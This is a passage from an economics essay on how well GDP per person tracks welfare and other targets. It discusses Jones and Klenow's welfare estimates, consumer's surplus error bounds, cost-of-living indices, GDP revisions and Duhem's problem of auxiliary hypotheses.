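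| China | 10.1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Malawi | 1.3 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The French worked 535 hours a year per person (counting children and the retired), compared with 877 in the United States, and leisure makes the largest difference to their welfare score. In Russia and all seven countries outside Europe and the United States, welfare was lower than GDP per person suggests, usually because people died younger.

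An error bound depends on the worst case, not the median. Among the 13 countries, the worst case is South Africa, whose survey dates from 1993. With both measured relative to the American level, its GDP per person was 2.2 times its welfare. The largest error in the other direction was for France, where the ratio was 0.73.

Some errors are much larger in the 2007 figures. Botswana's GDP per person was 25.1 percent of the American level, but its welfare was only 4.3 percent, so GDP overstated welfare nearly sixfold. AIDS had cut life expectancy to 52, consumption was very unequal, and less than half of GDP went to consumption. Botswana's gap is the largest among the countries Jones and Klenow list individually, but they list only some of the 152, so another country's may be larger.

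GDP per person can approximate welfare better when the comparison is limited to a few countries, but the correction that works for them may fail for others. In Britain, France, Italy and Spain, GDP per person was between 0.73 and 0.83 times welfare, so raising all four figures by about 28 percent would bring each within about 7 percent of welfare. GDP per person also ranks these four countries correctly by welfare. But in Norway and Ireland, the ratio was about 1.4 in 2007, so the same correction would make their figures much less accurate.

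Norway also shows how much depends on the definition of the target. It consumed only 46 percent of its GDP because it was saving much of its oil revenue. Jones and Klenow count only what people consume now, which puts Norwegian welfare at 81 percent of the American level, compared with 113 percent for GDP per person. If Norway had consumed the same share of GDP as the United States, their formula would give roughly 150 percent. Weitzman's approach counts net investment in full because it pays for later consumption. So GDP per person either overstates or understates Norwegian living standards, depending on whether the savings count. Jones and Klenow found that most differences in how much countries consume are long-lasting, which makes it reasonable to leave investment out for a place like Singapore, where GDP per person was 117 percent of the American level and welfare was 57 percent. Leaving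 it out is harder to defend for a country like Norway, which is saving for when its oil runs out.

Growth in GDP per person can also differ from growth in welfare. Between 1980 and 2007, Botswana's GDP per person grew by 6.3 percent a year, among the fastest rates in the world. Welfare grew by only 2.9 percent a year, because life expectancy fell from 60.5 to 52.1 years and people consumed a smaller share of output. More often, GDP growth understates welfare growth, because most people now live longer. In seven countries surveyed in the 1980s or early 1990s and again in the 2000s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year and GDP per person by 2.1 percent.

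### Two answers for Malawi

We can compare two countries by cutting consumption in the better one until Rawls is indifferent between them (the *equivalent variation*), or by raising consumption in the worse one until he is indifferent (the *compensating variation*). Jones and Klenow use the equivalent variation for their main results. The two measures nearly agree for rich countries, but they differ widely for Malawi. American welfare is 106 times Malawi's under the equivalent variation and 796 times under the compensating variation.

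The two methods put different values on the years of life that people in Malawi don't get. Life expectancy there was 50, compared with 77 in the United States. The life expectancy terms are

- equivalent variation: *u*(Malawi) × (*e*(Malawi) − *e*(US))/*e*(US)
- compensating variation: *u*(US) × (*e*(Malawi) − *e*(US))/*e*(Malawi).

Average consumption in Malawi was a little over 1 percent of the American level, a ratio whose logarithm is about −4.3. Adding this to *ū*, which is 5, makes a year of life in Malawi worth less than 1 unit, compared with nearly 5 for an American year. In the equivalent variation, the 27 missing years would have been lived in Malawian poverty, so Rawls loses little by not living them. In the compensating variation, they would have been lived at an American standard, so compensating him for their loss takes an enormous amount of consumption.

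This explains why, in the table, early death cut welfare by 32 percent in Malawi and by 43 percent in South Africa, even though Malawians died about ten years earlier than South Africans. Jones and Klenow say the small effect in very poor countries "seems extreme", and they chose the equivalent variation because it is the more cautious option.

American GDP per person was about 77 times Malawi's. Relative to the United States, GDP therefore overstates Malawian welfare by a factor of 1.4 on one method and about 10 on the other. Better data wouldn't narrow this range, because each method correctly measures a different thing. How many times better off Americans are depends on which method is chosen.

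### What the measure leaves out

Jones and Klenow call their assumptions strong. They leave out illness that doesn't kill, the natural environment, crime and political freedom, and they assume that everyone in the world has the same preferences. Jones and Klenow (2016) add in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* that they ignore what people care about beyond themselves, such as their children's welfare, which could matter a lot because family sizes differ so much between countries. They also compare consumption across countries using international price comparisons, in which it is hard to adjust for the quality of schools and hospitals.

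The value placed on life is the weakest part of the calculation for poor countries. The formula implies that the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth $5.9 million in the United States, about $200,000 in China and about $10,000 in Malawi. These figures follow from the logarithm in the utility function, and Jones and Klenow admit that there is little evidence from poor countries to check them against. The formula gives a year of life a negative value for some people in the poorest countries.

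They tested how much such choices matter. Valuing an American life at $5 million instead of $6 million lowers the median gap between GDP per person and welfare from 35 to 30 percent, and valuing it at $7 million raises the gap to 40 percent. The gap is 44 percent with the compensating variation and 45 percent with a utility function that penalises low consumption more heavily. The typical gap is large in every version they tried, but the exact figure for any one country is much less certain.

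### GDP and basic needs

The best defence of GDP covers only part of the standard of living, the basics of material life such as food, clean water, schooling and child survival. Pritchett and Lewis (2026) make this defence in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, responding to development researchers who play down economic growth. These include leaders of the research organisation J-PAL, who argued in 2021 that social programmes are "equally important".

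Pritchett and Lewis started with 22 measures of living conditions, health, education and the environment from the Legatum Prosperity Index, and rescaled each so that the worst country gets 1 and the best gets 100. To avoid a circular argument, they chose the "basic" measures without looking at GDP, keeping those that were highly correlated with most of the others. This left 14 measures, including nutrition, shelter, life expectancy and primary schooling. They combined these into a single score for 167 countries and fitted a curve to predict it from GDP per person. The curve accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the score.

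The scores of the poorest and richest countries are more informative than the 81 percent. No country with a GDP per person of about $2,000 or less (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices) scored above 42. Of those at about $27,000 or more, only oil-rich Equatorial Guinea scored below 74. Pritchett and Lewis conclude that a high GDP per person is "empirically necessary" and, with that one exception, "empirically sufficient" for a high level of basics. This is much closer to an error bound than a correlation is, because it limits the scores of individual countries. Apart from Equatorial Guinea, every country in the richer group scored at least 32 points higher than every country in the poorer one.

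To check whether this depends on a convenient choice of measures and weights, Pritchett and Lewis built 100,000 other scores, each combining one randomly chosen measure from each of seven areas of life, with random weights. GDP accounted for 33 percent of the variation even in the score it predicted worst, an odd one with almost three-quarters of its weight on child wasting and fine-particle air pollution. When all seven measures had equal weights, the lowest figure was 63 percent.

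These results apply only to basics. The environmental measures, mental health and university education all failed the test for being basic. For the eight measures that failed, GDP typically accounted for only 15 percent of the variation, and obesity, smoking and drug use were worse in richer countries. A pattern across countries cannot prove that growth alone would deliver the basics, because healthier and better-educated people also produce more.

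The relationship also flattens as countries get richer. At around $6,450 per person, one percent more GDP goes with a score about 0.46 percent higher, but at around $27,000 the score is only 0.20 percent higher. On another index, the Social Progress Imperative's measure of basic human needs, the figure falls from 0.42 to 0.05. Most people in rich countries already have clean water and primary schools, so additional GDP is a poor guide to whether they have the basics. The economics writer Noah Smith has defended GDP on similar grounds, chiefly as a guide to the progress of poorer countries.

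### Output that does not reach residents

GDP can also rise without any change in what a country's residents have. In a paper on the World Bank's international price comparisons for 2017, the economists Angus Deaton and Paul Schreyer warned that GDP includes transactions that have little to do with residents' material wellbeing. The best-known case is Ireland, whose GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. The statisticians had followed the rules for measuring GDP correctly, but anyone using GDP to measure living standards would have greatly overstated how much richer Irish households had become.

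The rules for national accounts have since changed, but they still don't make GDP a measure of welfare. In June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council recognised the new edition of the international rulebook, and its stronger links to broader measures of well-being, in *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). According to slides from the UN Statistics Division (2025), the edition has three new chapters on well-being and sustainability, and countries are due to adopt it by 2029–30. *Progressing Beyond GDP*, by Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues at several UN bodies (2026), reports that statisticians are also working on how to subtract the depletion of natural resources from net domestic product. This would bring the accounts closer to Weitzman's assumption that they cover all capital. The same report calls GDP growth "a rough proxy" for the standard of living.

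The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, a separate group appointed by the Secretary-General, published its final report, *Counting What Counts*, in May 2026. *Counting What Counts* describes how GDP slowly became "a proxy for overall societal well-being". The group wants to keep GDP but add a dashboard of 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, homicide and air pollution. Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals. Figures for several indicators currently arrive two to four years late, whereas most governments publish GDP every quarter.

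Like Sen's partial ordering, a dashboard leaves some comparisons undecided. The group acknowledges that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when health improves but safety gets worse. Its members considered combining the indicators into one number but could not agree on how. They illustrate two ways to do it. One adjusts household income up or down according to inequality. The other also reduces income where health, the environment or other conditions fall short of a benchmark. The second resembles Jones and Klenow's measure and has the same difficulty with weights. Researchers have estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, but nobody has such an estimate for several of the other indicators.

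Governments disagree too. According to a United Nations timeline (2026), some of those consulted wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. In November 2026, Spain and Malaysia restarted the talks, which should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. The talks have therefore not yet produced a defined target, which is the first condition of the bounded-error requirement.

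### Which comparisons GDP per person can settle

If we adopt Jones and Klenow's definition of welfare, we can express both GDP per person and welfare as percentages of the American level and test the other conditions. In the 13 countries, GDP per person was between 0.73 and 2.16 times welfare. So if one of these countries has more than about three times (2.16/0.73) the GDP per person of another, it must also have higher welfare. Adding the countries that Jones and Klenow list for 2007 raises the required ratio to about 8, because of Botswana.

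These ratios describe particular countries and years, so a careful user would allow a wider margin for a new case. They are still enough to settle many comparisons between rich and poor countries. American GDP per person was about 18 times India's and 77 times Malawi's, and no plausible weight on health or leisure would reverse either ranking. The size of the difference in welfare is less certain, since for Malawi it could be a factor of 106 or 796.

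A bound this wide is useless for most other purposes. It can't show whether a country with twice its neighbour's GDP per person has a higher standard of living, let alone one twice as high. On average across the 13 countries, doubling GDP per person goes with about 2.2 times the welfare, so Kuznets's "twice as well off" is a reasonable guess for a typical pair. But it can be far off for a particular pair. In 2007, Botswana had three times Zimbabwe's GDP per person but only about 40 percent higher welfare.

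GDP per person was 49 percent higher in the United States than in France, but welfare was only 9 percent higher. The welfare gap is about 8 points on a scale where the United States is 100. Jones and Klenow's two methods of measuring welfare differ by 5 points for France in the same year, and neither includes illness, crime or the environment, so the evidence doesn't settle which country had the higher standard of living.

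## Economic measures that come with error bounds

Economists can put much tighter limits on the error for some narrower questions than for the standard of living. For instance, they can calculate fairly precisely how much a rise in the price of gasoline costs a driver. Cost-of-living indexes and published GDP, as a measure of output, also have error estimates, though looser ones.

### Consumer's surplus

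The French engineer Jules Dupuit was the first to think of consumer's surplus, the most a buyer would have paid for something, minus its price. The English economist Alfred Marshall set out the idea in a privately printed work of 1879, apparently without knowing of Dupuit, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer's Surplus*.

Economists like the measure because they can calculate it from a demand curve, which gives the quantity people buy at each price. When a price goes up by a cent, the buyer loses a cent on each unit they still buy. Adding up these losses over the whole price rise gives the lost surplus, which is the area under the demand curve between the old and new prices.

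Economists usually want to know the *compensating variation*, the change in income that would exactly offset the price change. It differs slightly from the lost surplus because compensation is itself income. A driver who receives money to make up for a rise in gasoline prices will spend a little of it on gasoline, and those extra gallons also cost more than they used to.

In *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology* (1976), the economist Robert Willig worked out how large the difference can be. Let *S* be the lost surplus, *m* the buyer's income and *η* the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one percent. Then

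(compensating variation − *S*)/*S* ≈ *ηS*/(2*m*).

This can be seen by raising the price gradually and compensating the buyer along the way. The payments start at zero and end near *S*, so on average they raise the buyer's income by about *S*/2, or a share *S*/(2*m*) of it. Purchases are then higher by *η* times that share, and the compensation must be higher in the same proportion.

Suppose a price rise causes a household with an income of $50,000 and an income elasticity of 1 to lose $1,000 of surplus. The error is 1 × 1,000/(2 × 50,000), or 1 percent, so the household needs about $1,010 in compensation. The equivalent variation, the most it would pay to stop the price rise, is about $990. The lost surplus lies between these two amounts.

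### The conditions for Willig's result

Willig's rule of thumb applies when the error it gives is at most 5 percent and the surplus is at most 90 percent of income. The income elasticity of demand doesn't have to be constant. If it stays between two known limits as the price changes, putting each limit into the formula gives lower and upper bounds on the error.

For larger errors, Willig gave exact formulas. If the elasticity is constant and isn't 1, the compensating variation for a price rise is

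*m* × [(1 + (1 − *η*)*S*/*m*)^(1/(1 − *η*)) − 1].

Glick, Lozada and Bush (2022), in *Why Economists Should Support Populist Antitrust Goals*, point out that Willig's own table includes large errors. With an elasticity of 5 and a surplus of 15 percent of income, the compensating variation is 71.6 percent above the surplus, and the equivalent variation is 26.1 percent below it.

That combination must be rare. Income elasticities average 1 when weighted by spending on each good, so a good with an elasticity of 5 takes up at most a fifth of spending, unless richer people buy less of some other good. Its price would have to rise by at least 75 percent to cost the buyer 15 percent of income. Even then, a user who knows the elasticity can see from the formula that the error is large.

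A bigger problem is that Willig's result is about one person, while economists usually have the demand curve of a whole market. Glick and colleagues explain that a market behaves like a single buyer only under conditions that few economists find realistic. An analyst with data on individual households can apply the formula to each one and add up the results, but if only market totals are available, the analyst needs a further assumption about how incomes and tastes vary.

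The economist Michael Hanemann (1979), in a comment also called *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology*, found that the formulas can give impossible answers. The compensation for a price rise can never be more than the extra cost of the buyer's old purchases, because that much money would let the buyer keep making them. In one of Hanemann's demand curves, purchases equal 1 minus the price plus income, and income is 1. At a price of 0.5, the buyer takes 1.5 units. If the price doubles to 1, an extra 0.75 would pay for the same 1.5 units, but solving for the compensation gives 0.82. The fault is in the demand curve, which implies that a fully compensated buyer would buy more as the price rose. Demand curves fitted to real data can have the same fault over part of their range, so Hanemann wants analysts to check for it before using the formulas.

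Weitzman's *Consumer's Surplus as an Exact Approximation When Prices Are Appropriately Deflated* gives a weaker guarantee for cases where many prices change at once. A standard formula values the changes in purchases at the old prices and then adds half of each price change times the change in quantity. Weitzman proved that if we first adjust the new prices for inflation with a suitable index, this formula differs from the equivalent variation only by third-order terms, so halving all the changes cuts the error to about an eighth. Like the prime number theorem, this result doesn't bound the error in any particular case.

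### Hausman's objection

In *Exact Consumer's Surplus and Deadweight Loss* (1981), Jerry Hausman objected that economists often want the *deadweight loss* of a tax, and an estimate of this can be far off even when the estimate of the surplus is nearly right. The deadweight loss is what the tax costs buyers beyond the revenue it raises. A gasoline tax, for example, leads some drivers to give up trips they would have enjoyed, and the government collects nothing on the gasoline they don't buy.

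An example based on Hausman's is in a working paper by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, Johnson (1983), in *The Imprecision of Traditional Welfare Measures in Empirical Applications*. A tax adds 5 percent to the price of gasoline, and drivers bear all of it. A one percent rise in the price reduces purchases by 0.2 percent, or by 0.15 percent if drivers receive compensation. For a driver who spends $2,000 a year on gasoline, the figures come to:

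| | Using consumer's surplus | Using compensating variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the driver | $99.50 | $99.625 |
| Tax revenue | $99.00 | $99.25 |
| Deadweight loss | $0.50 | $0.375 |

The two costs to the driver differ by 12.5 cents, or about 0.1 percent. The two deadweight losses also differ by 12.5 cents, but that is a third of the correct figure. (A sentence in Johnson's text swaps the larger and smaller losses, but his table and formulas agree with the figures here.) When two large numbers are nearly equal, a tight percentage bound on each still allows a large percentage error in the difference between them.

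Johnson replies that neither deadweight loss is known well enough for this to matter. Economists have to estimate how drivers respond to prices and incomes. If each estimate has a standard error of 30 percent, the standard error of the 37.5 cents is about 15 cents, which is more than the 12.5 cents in dispute. The same uncertainty gives the driver's total cost a standard error of only about 0.2 percent, because most of that cost is the tax on gasoline the driver still buys.

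The cost to consumers is harder to estimate when part of a tax falls on sellers, because economists also have to estimate how the price responds. In one of Johnson's simulations, with standard errors of 50 percent, the 95 percent range for that cost ran from 20 to 170 percent of the average. When he valued an entire new project with no known point on the demand curve, the range ran from −60 to 515 percent, which is too wide to show whether the project is worth building.

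Johnson is right about the relative size of the two errors, at least in his examples, but this isn't a reason to use consumer's surplus for deadweight loss. The exact measure comes from the same demand estimates, so switching to it removes the approximation error without requiring more data. Collecting more data would shrink the estimation error but leave the 12.5-cent approximation error unchanged. Hausman and Newey (1995), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Exact Consumers Surplus and Deadweight Loss*, later showed how to estimate the exact measures without assuming a particular shape for the demand curve, and how to calculate the sampling error. They applied the method to gasoline.

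The choice between exact measures can also change a decision. Suppose preventing the price rise would cost $1,000 for the household that would need $1,010 to accept it but would pay only $990 to stop it. Preventing the rise is worthwhile by the first figure but not by the second. Glick and colleagues show that merger decisions can have the same problem. A regulator who follows one rule consistently may block a merger that it would see no reason to undo had it already happened, or approve a merger and then want to reverse it. These conflicts can arise only when the cost falls between the two measures, so Willig's formula at least shows when they are possible.

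All these bounds apply to an amount of money and don't cover how much the money matters to the person who loses it. Glick and his co-authors object that adding up surpluses counts a dollar lost by a poor buyer the same as a dollar gained by a rich shareholder. Measuring surplus more accurately would not answer that objection.

### When nobody knows the demand curve

An analyst often knows how much people bought at two prices but not at the prices in between. Many studies connect the two points with a straight line or a curve from a standard family. Zi Yang Kang and Shoshana Vasserman's *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis* (2022) instead finds the smallest and largest welfare losses consistent with the assumptions the analyst is willing to make.

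Suppose the price of a concert ticket rises from $10 to $15 and sales fall from 100 to 80. If people never buy more at a higher price, sales at any price from $10 to $15 would be between 80 and 100. The lost consumer surplus is therefore at least 80 × $5 = $400 and at most 100 × $5 = $500. Assuming a straight demand curve between the two observed points gives $450, which can't be wrong by more than $50.

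These limits allow for buyers who behave very strangely. For the loss to reach $500, all 20 lost customers would have to accept every increase until the price hit $15, then leave together. We can rule this out by limiting the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a one percent change in price. Kang and Vasserman prove that the largest and smallest possible losses then come from demand curves made of two pieces, with the elasticity at one limit on the first piece and at the other limit on the second. If we assume that the elasticity is always between −0.3 and −0.8, the loss on the concert tickets must be between about $434 and $456. Any figure near the middle of that range is within 3 percent of the true loss, even though we don't know the demand curve.

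The range is narrow because the loss is an area, and two demand curves with very different slopes at a given price can still enclose nearly the same area between the two known points.

Kang and Vasserman also found that the demand curves economists usually choose often give extreme answers. If demand falls less and less steeply as the price rises, a straight line gives the largest possible loss. If demand becomes more responsive at higher prices, as Marshall assumed, a curve with constant elasticity gives the smallest. An economist who picks one of these curves for convenience may not realize that the resulting estimate is at one end of the range.

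How much this matters varies. For the American tariffs of 2018, Kang and Vasserman found that the deadweight losses consistent with standard assumptions in trade economics spanned a range whose width was a third of the usual estimate. For a Californian programme of energy subsidies, they found that the earlier finding of a net loss held for a large set of demand curves. All these bounds hold only if the demand curve doesn't shift between the two observations. If the band at the more expensive concert was also more popular, the two points lie on different curves and the bounds don't apply.

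### Bounds on the cost of living

Hanemann's limit on compensation is also the idea behind the oldest bound on the cost of living. A *cost-of-living index* is the least a buyer must spend at new prices to live as well as before, divided by the least they had to spend at old prices. An index of 1.4 means the same standard of living costs 40 percent more.

A statistician can observe a shopping basket but not a standard of living. The *Laspeyres index* is the cost of the old basket at new prices divided by its cost at old prices. The *Paasche index* is the same ratio for the new basket.

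Suppose bread and rice both cost $1 a kilo, and a shopper buys 10 kilos of each. The price of bread then doubles, and she switches to 7 kilos of bread and 14 of rice.

- The old basket cost $20 and would now cost $30, so the Laspeyres index is 1.50.
- The new basket costs $28 and would have cost $21 before, so the Paasche index is about 1.33.

With $30, the shopper could buy the old basket and be as well off as before. She may be able to reach the same standard of living for less by buying more rice, so the true index for her old standard of living is at most 1.50. The Paasche index gives a lower bound, but for her new standard of living. The new basket, at $28, is the cheapest way to reach that standard at new prices, but at old prices she might have reached it for less than $21. The true index for her new standard of living is therefore at least 28/21, or 1.33.

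These limits apply to two different numbers, because a price rise may affect someone more at one standard of living than at another. If bread becomes more expensive and poor people spend a larger share of their income on it, the index is higher for a poor shopper. In 1924 the Russian economist Alexander Konüs proved that there is always some standard of living between the old and the new one at which the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures. If the shopper would divide her spending in the same proportions whatever her income, the true index is the same at every standard of living, and both limits apply to it.

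Our shopper's tastes lead her to always spend half her money on each food, so her true index is the square root of the product of the two price ratios, √(2 × 1), or about 1.41. This is inside the limits. Someone who knew only the two limits could guess the midpoint, 1.42, and be sure that it was off by no more than 0.09. Prices and purchases alone give this useful bound on a quantity that nobody can observe.

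The proof assumes that the shopper's tastes don't change and that she can buy the same goods in both periods. If a new food appears, the new basket can't be priced at the old prices, because the food didn't have one. The usual remedy is to estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the food, and use that as its old price. This requires extending the demand curve beyond the prices at which sales were observed. Hausman did this in the 1990s for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, then a new breakfast cereal, and concluded that ignoring new brands made the official price index for cereal much too high. The economist Timothy Bresnahan disputed the result.

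### The Boskin Commission

In 1995, the US Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to estimate how much the Consumer Price Index (CPI) overstated the rise in the cost of living. They reported in December 1996 that it overstated the rise by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

| Source of the overstatement | Percentage points a year |
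|---|---|
| Switching between broad types of goods, such as from beef to chicken | 0.15 |
| Switching within a type, such as between kinds of apple | 0.25 |
| Moving to cheaper shops | 0.10 |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.10 |

The first two lines are the gap between a fixed basket and a true index from the bread and rice example. Economists can estimate them fairly well by calculating the index in different ways from the same prices. More than half of the total comes from the last line, where the evidence was thinnest. Estimating it meant judging how many dollars better a 1996 television was than a 1986 one, and for many products the commission relied on scattered studies or its members' own estimates. The commission's range is therefore an informed judgement about the likely error, rather than a limit like 1.33 or 1.50.

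A small range of error for one year also becomes a wide one over 25 years. If the CPI rises by 3 percent a year for that long and the overstatement is 1.1 points a year, the index ends up 31 percent too high. The error is about 22 percent if the overstatement is 0.8 points, and about 48 percent if it is 1.6 points. Anyone who uses the CPI to compare today's incomes with those of 25 years ago would need to allow for that whole range.

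The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the CPI, has since dealt with much of the substitution problem. In 1999, it adopted a formula for most types of goods that allows for some switching within each type. In 2002, it began publishing a second index, the chained CPI, which also allows for switching between types and has usually risen about a quarter of a percentage point less per year. It has also updated the basket more often, and every year since 2023.

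Quality and new products are still a problem. In 2003, the Federal Reserve economists David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd reviewed the evidence and estimated that the CPI was too high by about 0.9 points a year, with a range from 0.3 to 1.4. Brent Moulton, who had worked on official price and output statistics for decades, put the figure at 0.85 in 2018. The statistical agency also publishes sampling errors for the CPI, which are only a few hundredths of a point for a typical monthly change. These measure how much the figure might vary if the agency had visited different shops, so they don't cover the bias, which would be the same whichever shops it visited.

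### Revisions to GDP

GDP per person is an estimate of the output per person that a country actually produced, and it is much closer to that output than to welfare. The rules of the national accounts define this output in some detail, and the estimate and the true value are in the same currency. We still need to know how large the error is.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, before much of the data has arrived. It fills the gaps with projections, then revises the figure in each of the next two months and in later annual updates. Over the past three decades, the average revision to the growth rate between the first and the latest estimate has been about 1.2 percentage points, ignoring direction. Upward and downward revisions have nearly cancelled out.

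The first estimate of GDP is a good approximation of how much the country produced but a poor one of how fast output was growing. The average revision of 1.2 points is large compared with typical growth of 2 or 3 percent. But American statisticians report quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is about four times the change in the quarter, so the same revision is only about 0.3 percent of the level of GDP.

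Some revisions are much larger than the average. In January 2009, BEA estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Later estimates put the fall at more than 8 percent. Congress had the smaller figure when it was deciding on the size of its stimulus package. Missing data are hardest to project when the economy changes direction, so the errors tend to be large when people most need the figure.

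Recent revisions have been similar. BEA first estimated growth for the second quarter of 2025 at 3.0 percent, then revised it to 3.3 and later 3.8 percent over the next two months. In 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics revised its estimate of the economy's size at the end of 2021 from 1.2 percent below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6 percent above it. This revision of under 2 percent of GDP reversed a common story about Britain's slow recovery.

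### The gap between spending and income

A revision is the difference between two estimates, and the later one may be wrong too. Statisticians have another check, because all spending on output is income for someone. BEA adds up spending to get GDP, and separately adds up wages, profits and other incomes to get gross domestic income. Without errors, the two totals would be equal.

Let the error in GDP be *a* and the error in gross domestic income be *b*. Since both have the same target, the gap between the two totals is *a* − *b*, and

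|*a* − *b*| ≤ |*a*| + |*b*|.

If the totals are 2 percent apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 1 percent or more. This gives a minimum for the larger error, which can show that a claimed bound is too tight. It gives no maximum, because both totals could be wrong in the same direction, as they may be if both omit a builder's undeclared cash income.

In the American figures for 2023 and early 2024, income grew much more slowly than spending, and some economists suspected that GDP overstated the economy's strength. In September 2024, BEA revised real income growth for the second quarter of that year from 1.3 to 3.4 percent. Most of the gap closed, and the income total turned out to have been further off than the spending total.

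Errors are much larger in some poorer countries. In 2014, Nigeria's statisticians replaced accounts that were based on the economy of 1990 and barely included mobile phone companies or the film industry. Their estimate of GDP for 2013 rose by 89 percent. Comparing countries adds the problem of converting currencies. In 2007, after a new round of international price comparisons, the World Bank cut its estimate of China's economy, adjusted for price differences, by about 40 percent. An error margin based on revisions to American GDP doesn't apply to Nigeria's GDP or to the ratio of Chinese to American output.

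### Should agencies publish their errors?

In *On the Accuracy of Economic Observations* (1950), the economist Oskar Morgenstern complained that economists report figures with a precision no physicist would claim. He wanted the producers of economic statistics to state the error in each one. Kuznets, for example, had thought a margin of error of about 10 percent was reasonable for his own estimates of national income.

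Morgenstern criticized growth rates especially harshly. Suppose GDP is 100 one year and 103 the next, and each figure is within 1 percent of the truth. Output may have grown by anywhere from 1 to 5 percent. This range overstates the uncertainty if the errors persist from year to year, as when statisticians miss the same cash-paid builders both times.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, revived the complaint in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2015. Agencies still announced most figures as single numbers, he wrote, and left readers to assume the error was zero or to guess at it. He separated three kinds of uncertainty. Some goes away as more data arrive, as with early GDP estimates. Some is permanent, like the uncertainty that remains when people don't answer a survey. Some comes from disagreement about the concept being measured, such as how to adjust for the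 seasons.

Manski is known for working out what data show without convenient assumptions. Suppose 80 percent of people answer a survey and 5 percent of those are unemployed, so that unemployed respondents make up 4 percent of everyone. If none of the nonrespondents are unemployed, the true rate is 4 percent, and if all of them are, it is 24 percent. A published figure of 5 percent assumes that nonrespondents are like respondents. That may be roughly right, and nobody thinks the rate is 24 percent, but an agency that published both bounds would show how much its figure depends on that assumption.

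Agencies can reasonably say that GDP has no standard error to publish, because they don't calculate it from one random sample. BEA and the British statistical office do publish histories of their revisions, which a reader can use to estimate a rough margin of error for a new figure. Since 2007, the Bank of England's charts of economic growth have included a range of probabilities for past quarters as well as future ones, because the Bank doesn't treat the official figure for last year as settled.

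In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues at Cambridge published five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website, in which giving readers a numerical range lowered their trust in the figures only slightly. Vaguer verbal warnings lowered it more. The experiments addressed some officials' worry that people would stop trusting statistics that came with a range.

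## What a test with a proxy shows about a theory

Economists often use GDP per person to test a theory about the standard of living, for instance that some policy raises it. The argument usually goes like this:

1. If the theory is true, the policy raises the standard of living.
2. When the policy changes the standard of living, it changes GDP per person in the same direction.
3. So if the theory is true, the policy raises GDP per person.
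4. GDP per person did rise in the countries that adopted the policy.
5. So the data support the theory.

Critics usually attack the fourth step by asking whether the policy caused the rise. Even if it did, the argument still depends on the second step, which is an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an extra assumption needed to derive an observable prediction from a theory.

This assumption is about the changes that one policy causes. Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per person and welfare, but they compared countries, so it is only indirect evidence for the assumption. Extra heartbeats were also correlated with a higher risk of death, but patients who took drugs to suppress them died more often.

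### Testing the theory and the auxiliary together

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. But the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, so Foucault's result didn't show whether the projectile theory or one of these other assumptions was wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart to make a diagnosis the way a watchmaker can take apart a watch.

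Duhem thought this problem was special to physics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, later philosophers have mostly concluded that it affects every science. The same entry shows how hard it can be to know which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

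What we should blame depends partly on how confident we were in each assumption beforehand. Suppose we think a theory about a policy is 90 percent likely to be true, and that GDP is 70 percent likely to move in the same direction as the standard of living. To keep things simple, suppose these are independent and that the policy must move both quantities one way or the other. GDP then falls if exactly one of the two assumptions is false:

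- Only the auxiliary is false: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent.
- Only the theory is false: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 percent.

If GDP falls, the probability that the theory is true is still 27/34, or 79 percent. The probability of the auxiliary drops from 70 to 21 percent. A supporter of the policy could therefore reasonably conclude that GDP was the wrong thing to look at.

A successful prediction has the same weakness. If we first think the theory is 50 percent likely and GDP then rises, the theory's new probability equals the probability we gave the auxiliary. The theory therefore rises to 90 percent if we gave the auxiliary 90 percent, but we learn nothing about the theory if we gave the auxiliary only 50 percent. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only make us more certain that GDP rose.

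Many tests rely on several auxiliary assumptions. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) imagines testing whether introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells some students that they failed an exam, then asks them to make up stories and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. This assumes that the bad news makes students anxious and that their stories reflect what they want. But a top student might be angry instead, and a weak one might have expected to fail. Meehl considers these assumptions arguably as doubtful as the theory. If three independent assumptions are each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51 percent.

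### What an error bound would add

Suppose the standard of living has a dollar value and GDP per person is always within $1,500 of it. If a policy raises GDP per person from $40,000 to $44,000, error can account for at most $3,000 of the increase, so the standard of living must have risen by at least $1,000. If GDP per person had risen by only $2,500, the standard of living could have risen or fallen.

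The error bound is also an auxiliary hypothesis, so Duhem's point still applies. But researchers can check the bound by calibration, without assuming anything about the policy, as long as the country is within its domain both with and without the policy.

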